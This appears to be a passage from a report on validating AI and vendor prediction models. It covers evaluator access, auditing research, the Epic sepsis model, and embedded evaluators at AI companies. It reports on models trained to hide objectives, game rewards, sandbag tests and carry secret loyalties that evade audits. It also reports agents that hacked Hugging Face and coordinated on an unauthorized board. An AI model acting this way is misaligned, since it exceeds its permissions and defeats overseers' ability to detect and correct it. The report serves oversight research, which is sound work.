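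Companies that sign the Code of Practice must evaluate their models themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. The companies must give these outside evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, log-probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and past test results, enough computing power and engineering help, and enough time. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

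Companies also may not store or analyze test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This matters because a developer that keeps the tests can train its next model to pass them, and later clean results would then mean very little.

A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, it must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, so a new flagship model would rarely qualify. The second is when the company searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption looks easier to abuse, since the company runs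 the search and judges who is qualified.

The weakest point may be the phrase "as appropriate", which governs how much access evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues tried to make the phrase concrete by proposing three access levels, each including everything in the level below. They matched the levels to three standards in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching standard |
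|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; chain of thought; filters on or off | Instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, safeguards and how well they perform | Best practice |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods behind internal tests | State of the art |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients (which show how small internal changes affect the output), custom training, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, internal access rules | More innovative |

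Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think frontier companies could already offer AL2.

The match with the Code is their interpretation, and it seems generous to developers. They based their view of best practice partly on what companies were already doing, so the minimum stays low if every company is slow to grant more access. Yet the Code's examples of adequate access include activations and gradients, which appear only at AL3, so a company that offered AL1 for its most capable new model would have to explain why that was adequate.

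### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access to models with access to the company.

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of black-box access, with some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
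| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box access, with logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Sloppy safety practices; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
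| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, down to the hardware, that assume the company may be cheating | Deliberate deception | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They were much less sure about the upper levels, which they thought might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

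The scale is useful because it discourages readers from trusting a report too much. After three weeks of queries, an AAL-1 auditor can conclude that she found no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. This doesn't show that the company is safe, because she has accepted most of its statements at face value and may know nothing about its other models.

But a single assurance level can obscure differences in the kinds of access an evaluator had. An evaluator might have white-box access to one model without being allowed to interview anyone, and no level describes that combination well. The access needed also depends on the claim. Testing a claim about bias in a hiring tool takes many queries and few interviews, while testing a claim about how staff use an unreleased model takes many interviews and few queries. An assurance level is therefore helpful for labeling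 a finished audit, but it doesn't replace a statement of the claim.

### The exchange rate between access, data and computing power

If a developer refuses one kind of access, a validator may be able to compensate with more tests or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this works. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the target model the auditor could access, how many queries or responses it had, and how large it was, and they ran every combination 64 times.

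In the first task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing more of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is measured from a model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

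The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved when it could see the raw score behind the prediction, and again when it could see activations from the layer nearest the output and the layer nearest the input. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

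The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Transcripts available | Without any internal layer | With one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
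| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Adding one layer of activations therefore helped more than using thirty times as much data. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The trade-off between layers and data varied between models, though, and on one of the four, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

These results suggest a compromise. A developer that will not hand over the weights might still let an evaluator read one layer of activations on the developer's own servers, which could provide most of the benefit for some claims.

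The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance on two of the models. More training data usually made this slightly worse. An auditor of a new frontier model has no labeled collection of that model's lies, so her results would probably be closer to the lower figure. The models in the first two tasks were also tiny, with only five input features, so the broad pattern seems more likely than the exact rates to hold for large models.

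### Whether deeper access helps auditors in practice

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors then tried to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed could only send queries, whereas auditors with the weights and training data found the objective.

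The result was used to argue for deep access, but it comes from one model and only one team without that access. It also cannot show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. In another 2025 experiment, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging).

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. In the most successful one,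 a second AI model wrote many varied text fragments for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The agent often failed to use what the tools showed. For example, one model had a hidden habit of faking solutions to programming problems. A tool that reads activations picked up features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

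This does not refute the 2025 result, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a human expert or a stronger AI might have followed up the clue. The agent also lacked the training data that the successful human teams had. But the comparison suggests that validators should ask for better ways to query a model before they spend months negotiating for its weights. An ordinary chat window does not let them make the model continue raw text or start its answer with words they choose, but a developer can offer both without revealing any internals.

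Better querying still has limits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly serve someone's interests under a particular condition. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty when auditors did not know whose interests the model served, even if they knew the condition. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. With no detections in 30 trials, a single combination could still have a detection rate of up to about 10% by the 3/n rule, but the failure across all of those combinations is hard to dismiss.

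Extra evidence can also make an audit look more thorough than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares audit reports written with different kinds of evidence. Reports based on white-box evidence cited about ten items each, while those based on black-box evidence cited about four. When the researchers shuffled the white-box evidence so that it was no longer relevant to the case, the reports still cited almost ten. A client who judged these reports by counting references to a model's internals would therefore have rated the relevant and shuffled versions about equally thorough.

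Validators can test their skill by searching for faults that someone else has planted. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes such a test, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. The researchers hid the planted flaws inside its query tool, so that flawed and sound medical models answered in the same form. They let it see the weights of only two models, neither of which had a planted flaw. That part of the experiment can reveal false alarms, but it can't show whether white-box access helps an auditor find real faults.

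### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about granting access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defense think tank RUSI, describes seven security risks, including theft of a model, tampering with it and misuse of an evaluator's credentials. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, after which nobody could recall them.

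Even black-box access carries some risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on OpenAI's answers, collected through large numbers of automated queries. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model through its query interface, and Goyal and colleagues note that others have extracted training data, which can include personal information. Thieves can also steal an evaluator's credentials, as METR found.

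It is less clear how much these cases justify restricting evaluators. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not necessarily involve outside evaluation. One involves DeepSeek, which was not an evaluator, and another involves a Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Google also supported their project, and like other developers it has an interest in how people judge these risks. Still, companies disclose few incidents, so a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe.

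Some other reasons for limiting access deserve less sympathy. Charnock and colleagues mention the staff time that evaluations take, possible release delays, and damage to the company's reputation if worrying behavior becomes public. The first two are real burdens, but a company can plan for them. The third is a reason to want a weaker evaluation, and a validator should not let a developer present it as a security concern.

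### Ways to make access secure

Most of the security risks have known remedies, many borrowed from mergers, financial audits and computer security, but each remedy requires the validator to give something up.

| Developer's concern | Possible arrangement | Cost to the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site | She may be unable to use all her own tools |
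| Copying through mass queries | Limits on the number of queries, with logs | She can run fewer tests |
| Stolen credentials | Temporary accounts that expire and open only what the job requires | Delays when the work changes direction |
| Leaks to competitors | Confidentiality agreements with penalties, and separate teams for separate parts of the audit | No one may see the whole picture |
| Exposure of personal data | Controlled searches of the training data instead of copies | She may miss what she did not think to search for |

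Before signing anything, a validator should calculate what the query limit would allow her to establish. If the developer allows her 1,000 queries and she finds no failures, she still cannot bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.3%. She therefore could not confirm a claim that the system fails only once in 100,000 queries.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, above all their unpublished tests. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, can in principle run the evaluator's tests on the developer's model without either party seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools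 must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

For now, the best option for deep access is probably a controlled interface or a room at the developer's office. Neither guarantees that the evaluator can study the right system. Goyal and colleagues point out that when METR investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in August 2026, its researchers could not query the main model involved.

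When a developer refuses access that a claim requires, the validator should narrow the claim. For example, if she can't test a helpful-only version or fine-tune the model, she can report that the released model gave no useful help with a cyberattack in 3,000 attempts, but not that it is unable to help. If the client needs the stronger statement, it has to get her the access or do without her approval.

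## Testing a vendor's model without its code

An organization that buys a model rarely gets the code, but it usually has records of its own customers or patients and of what happened to them later, which other outside evaluators lack. A bank's validator can check a model against old loan applications, and a hospital can check one against its patients' records. Several hospitals have done this with a model that warns of sepsis, though often after their staff had begun to rely on it.

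### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of its patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's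 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The table gives the results at an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

| Outcome | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 |
| Sepsis, without an alert | 1,709 (67% of all sepsis cases) |
| Alert, but no sepsis | 6,128 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

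The gap between the two AUCs came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. His team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but it answered a different question, so a buyer who only checked Epic's calculations would have found no errors.

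Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before launch (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The objection to the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have meant fewer false alerts but even more missed cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, since later versions of the model did better after local training.

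Epic's best argument was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The model raised alerts on about 38 patients for each of those 183. If a nurse needs five minutes per patient, catching one overlooked case of a deadly condition takes roughly three hours of work. Many hospitals would accept that if nurses still took the alerts seriously after a few dozen false ones.

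### What the second version showed

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients' records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally.

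| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures were largely accurate. But a hospital like Michigan's that used Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The model did worst at the two health systems that each consisted of a single large referral center, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

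A model with a good AUC can still produce many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of a sepsis model without local training on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Using one score per stay, as most studies do, the researchers found an AUC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, this method uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

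Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In the Tufts data, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later correct alerts. A validator should therefore test both the model's scores and the alerts staff will receive after any muting.

### A procedure for buyers

The validator should start by writing down the intended use: who will act on the output, when, and what they would do without it. She also needs to define the outcome the model is supposed to predict and set the pass mark before she sees the results, because choosing them afterward would let her pass almost any model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system. The same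 scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

She then asks the vendor for whatever it will disclose. Useful items that reveal few trade secrets include the definition of the outcome, the dates and places the training data cover, the list of inputs, the vendor's own test results at each site, and any uses it advises against. She should also list what the vendor refuses to provide.

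The next step is a test on the buyer's own data, if possible a silent one, in which the model produces scores that nobody acts on. Mass General Brigham ran a silent test for more than five months before deciding whether to use the model. Results from a test after launch are less reliable because alerts change what staff do. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may meet a definition of sepsis that depends on those orders, making the model look more accurate than it is.

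A bank can test a vendor's model without its code by running old loan applications through it, but the bank's records have two problems. They show who defaulted only among the applicants the bank approved, so the test shows little about the kinds of people it used to reject. The vendor may also have trained the model on some of the same loans, perhaps through a credit bureau. The validator can avoid this overlap by using loans made after the vendor's training data end.

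The validator should run the same records through a simple model that the bank builds itself, because the vendor's results might look impressive even if a simple model does nearly as well. Suppose the bank tests both models on 20,000 past loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. Among the 2,000 loans that each model rates riskiest, the vendor's model finds 450 of the defaults and the bank's model, a formula with four inputs, finds 420. If a default costs $8,000 on average, finding the 30 extra defaults is worth $240,000. If the vendor charges $300,000 to score that many applications, the bank should keep its formula.

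The validator can test how the vendor's model reacts by taking a few hundred real applications and changing one input at a time. If only an applicant's debts rise, the predicted risk should not fall, and spelling the street name differently should not change it. Some odd results will come from unrealistic combinations, such as a high income with no employer, so the validator should check a surprising case by hand before calling it a fault.

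A hospital can use its records to check whether a model is detecting an illness or reacting to doctors' suspicion of it. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, a common first step when someone suspects sepsis. Under the definition of sepsis they had used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Much of the model's apparent skill came after a doctor suspected sepsis, when a warning is less useful.

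Hospitals should limit their use of the model based on these results. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Because of this restriction, 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan met the definition of sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. A hospital with similar figures should tell emergency staff that a missing alert does not rule out sepsis. In the Mass General Brigham data, the model was also less accurate in intensive care than in the emergency department, so approval for one unit should not automatically cover the other.

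After launch, someone has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline over their study period. Counting alerts takes less work and gives an earlier warning. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic to see whether the volumes matched nurses' reports of too many alerts.

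A validator can also catch unannounced updates by submitting the same 200 test cases every week. A conventional model should give each case exactly the same score each time. If a score changes, either the vendor has altered the model or the way data reach it has changed, and she needs to know about either.

### SR 26-2 and the contract

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Banks should validate vendor products, using either their own staff or outsiders. They should understand a model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results against real outcomes. A bank that customizes the model should document and justify the changes and evaluate them as part of the validation.

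The 2011 guidance set more expectations for banks than SR 26-2 does. Sullivan & Cromwell note that banks were expected to get evidence from the vendor about how it had developed the model, and to have a contingency plan in case the vendor's service was disrupted. SR 26-2 does not explicitly call for such a plan, and the law firm advises banks that depend heavily on vendors to think carefully before dropping theirs.

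SR 26-2 also doesn't say how a bank should learn about a vendor's design and data if the vendor won't cooperate. The bank's main leverage is the contract, and that leverage is greatest before it signs, while the vendor can still lose the sale. A buyer that waits until after signing can also end up choosing a model without knowing how it was developed. Dutta and colleagues report that full details of how Epic developed the second version of its model are available to its customers, which doesn't help a hospital still deciding whether to buy.

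| Right | What the contract should provide | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A silent trial on the buyer's own records before full payment, with permission to keep the scores and share the results | The buyer discovers the errors once staff depend on the model |
| Notice of changes | A version number on every output, written notice of any change, and access to the old version while the buyer compares the two | The validation no longer covers the model in use, and nobody knows |
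| Exit | The right to leave without penalty if the model misses an agreed pass mark, with continued service during the switch | The buyer keeps using a model that it knows to be poor |

A buyer that can negotiate only one of these should probably choose the right to exit, because a vendor that can still lose the contract has a reason to answer questions and announce changes. The pass mark must be specific enough to settle a dispute, such as catching at least 60% of cases while flagging no more than 10% of patients, rather than a vague promise of "industry-leading accuracy."

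### How many cases a test needs

Small buyers face a problem that no contract can fix, which is that they don't have enough cases. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and expects about 80%. With n true cases, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) on either side of the estimate. To keep that margin to 5 percentage points, the hospital needs

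n = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246 cases.

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) generally suggests an interval no wider than 10 points in total, which is the same standard. Only patients who have the condition count toward the 246, so the number of admissions needed depends on how common the condition is. If 7% of admitted patients have it, the hospital needs about 3,500 admissions.

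| Share of patients with the condition | Patients needed for 246 cases |
|---|---|
| 7% | 3,500 |
| 4% | 6,200 |
| 2% | 12,300 |
| 0.9% | 27,300 |

The last row is close to what small rural hospitals face. The Mass General Brigham study included two of them. Together they had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that rate they would need more than a year to collect 246 cases, and one of them alone would need more than two years. A community bank that makes 400 business loans a year, of which 2% default, would need about 30 years to collect 246 defaults, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then.

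Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many published external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

A small hospital can still measure false alarms fairly quickly. If about 12% of alerts are correct, the same formula gives 162 flagged patients for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A model that flags 18% of patients would flag that many in about 900 admissions. The hospital could therefore learn within months how much of its nurses' time the model wastes, but it could not learn in that time how many cases the model misses, which matters more for patients.

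### Pooled validation or the vendor's word

Hospitals that are too small to test a model alone can test it together. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method, ran the analysis separately, and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. Five hospitals with 50 sepsis cases each could do the same and estimate the average sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Each hospital's own estimate would still have a margin of error of 11 points, and the average may not describe any of them well if the model works much better at some than at others.

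Attempts to turn pooled testing into a permanent service have struggled. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit with thousands of members, proposed a national network of labs to vet medical AI before hospitals bought it. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that members were still debating in October 2024 who the customers would be and who would pay. The plan collapsed in early 2025. CHAI's chief executive said doctors and nurses had proved more interested in monitoring models after launch. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year overseeing a handful of models. Federal health officials later attacked CHAI as a would-be regulator with ties to big technology companies.

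In the testing service that CHAI did certify, a company called BeeKeeperAI ran vendors' models on patient data from two medical schools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, the vendor paid for the testing and could decide whether to publish the results, and Mount Sinai, the parent organization of one of the schools, had invested in BeeKeeperAI. When the service opened, it had no models to test. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive explained that another validation could "create waves" for a vendor that had just started selling its product. If vendors publish only good results, hospitals will see a flattering selection even if every test is honest.

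In 2026, twelve large health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc, a vendor of diagnostic AI. AuntMinnie's *Twelve health systems form Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc* reports that Aidoc expects the group to share its first results in 2027 and that the health systems care for nearly 20 million patients a year. That should give them plenty of cases, but Aidoc supplies the technical platform, and ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* cautions that the project is not a vendor-neutral evaluation of competing systems.

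A buyer can instead rely on the vendor's own report. Epic's figures were far too optimistic for Michigan's patients in the first version of its model and about right in the second, and a hospital could not have told from the two reports which to believe. A vendor's report is probably good enough for a model that sorts incoming mail. For a model that affects medical treatment or large loans, a small buyer would do better to insist on a pooled study that neither the vendor nor its investors control, and then run a short silent test of its own to set the threshold and count the false alarms. If no such study exists, it could wait for larger buyers to publish one.

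### When the buyer does not want to know

A buyer has good reason to want an honest test, but the people who run the purchase often have other concerns. Suppose a hospital has paid $500,000 for a three-year license, and a test then shows that the model's alerts take up $300,000 of nurses' time a year and bring $200,000 in benefits. The hospital can't recover the license fee, so it would save $100,000 a year by stopping. But the executive who sponsored the purchase would have to explain the $500,000 only if the hospital stopped. She may also have promised the board a launch date.

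The lack of a replacement adds to the pressure. Epic supplied records software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021, and its sepsis model is built into that software. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) quotes Singh's argument that Epic deserved more scrutiny because it ran a "walled-garden app store" while also developing its own models.

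Bad results don't necessarily lead hospitals to drop a model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's first version. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used it for live alerts until they switched to the second version. One of them was Michigan's, whose data on the new version begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. The health systems may have had good reasons, since a poor warning system can be better than none. But Wong and colleagues write that they could not test both versions silently because the sites depended on the models for patient care. Once a buyer depends on a model that much, even a validator capable of effective challenge will find it hard to get the model withdrawn.

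SR 26-2 lets a bank use a model before validation is finished if there is, for example, "an urgent business need", provided that the bank considers limits on use or closer monitoring. The exception is reasonable during a sudden wave of fraud, but a sponsor in a hurry could also invoke it to meet a launch date that the sponsor chose, which is not an emergency. A bank can guard against this abuse by giving each exception an end date, after which the model switches off unless the validator has approved it.

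The best protection is to have an alternative ready before the test begins. If the bank can immediately use its simple four-input in-house model, the validator can reject the vendor's model without leaving the lending division with no model to use.

### General-purpose language models

Buyers of a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can follow much the same procedure, but several steps get harder. The vendor did not build the model for a single purpose, so the buyer has to define one. The buyer then validates its own application, which includes the model and the instructions, documents, tools and filters around it. A model that summarizes news articles well may still omit an important exclusion when it summarizes an insurance policy.

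Scoring summaries also takes more work than scoring predictions of whether a borrower will default. A summary can be wrong in many ways, so the validator needs written criteria and people to apply them. She should check how often two graders agree before relying on their scores. Public benchmarks offer limited help because their questions may be in the model's training data, whereas questions from the buyer's own files are less likely to be. She might compare the model with a simple baseline, such as keyword search, a standard template or a much cheaper language model.

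A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer doesn't show that the vendor has updated the model. The validator has to compare error rates between rounds of testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90%, she needs about 430 graded answers per round if each round uses new questions. She needs fewer if she repeats the same questions, as long as the vendor can't train on them.

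Notice of changes is more important with a vendor's model, and harder to get. Many organizations buy a product whose seller uses another company's model, and the seller may not know when that model changes. The contract should require the seller to name the model and version, pass on any notice it receives, and stay on a fixed version for as long as the model's developer offers it.

Banks have less guidance for buying generative or agentic AI because SR 26-2 does not cover it. In April 2026 the OCC (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems. The examiners' framework that the OCC issued in November includes vendor risk, testing and performance monitoring among its sixteen components.

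If the model can also take actions, such as issuing refunds, the validator has to test what it does as well as what it writes. She can run it on copies of the real systems, with fake accounts and some deliberately misleading requests. The bank can also enforce limits on use through the software around the model. If that software blocks any refund above $50, the bank does not have to rely on the model to follow the limit, and the validator can test the block without knowing the model's code.

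## Agreeing terms for evaluators inside AI companies

A bank or hospital usually gets a vendor's model after it is finished. Frontier AI companies use their own models long before release, and a model can do serious harm in that time. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies said they would let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems and staff. How much these evaluators can learn depends on their terms with the company, which the two sides should agree before the work starts.

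### Why evaluators moved inside

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated the attack on an unauthorized message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them in for six days, which critics thought gave METR too little time and access (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

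Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still using a model internally, for example if it tampers with its successor's training. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual.

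Apollo has an interest in this argument, since embedded evaluation would bring it work and influence, but its points about timing and procedures are still convincing. An evaluator who arrives a week before release can't prevent something that has already happened, and she can't find out how staff respond to alarms by sending the model questions. The point about tests is weaker, because a model may also recognize a test from an evaluator inside the company. Embedding helps with this only if she can also read records of what the model did during ordinary work.

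Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that leaders of AI companies called for controlling the pace of frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and that companies pledged to give these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his pledge on September 12, after Anthropic had made one. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on September 18, also links to posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

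### What the agreement has to settle

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The work mostly concerns whether models act against their developers' intentions during training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch models that do.

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months, or about six person-months for each of four broad claims, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also expects METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring of models.

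The table compares the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions with terms from the OpenAI pilots. Many of the pilot terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which is unusually specific about them.

| Term | The Forum's minimum | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Several evaluators covering AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | A separate focus for each assessor, mostly alignment and safeguards |
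| Systems | The same as highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Selected models and records; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Staff | Candid, direct one-on-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not pre-approved |
| Time and headcount | No figures | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
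| Workplace | The same spaces and tools as senior staff who assess similar risks | Transluce works on site, on devices that OpenAI provides |
| Disputes | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce goes to its OpenAI contact, then to executives and a board committee, which it can also approach directly |
| Conflicts and cooling-off | Disclosure and mitigation of conflicts; no set cooling-off period | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff; its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
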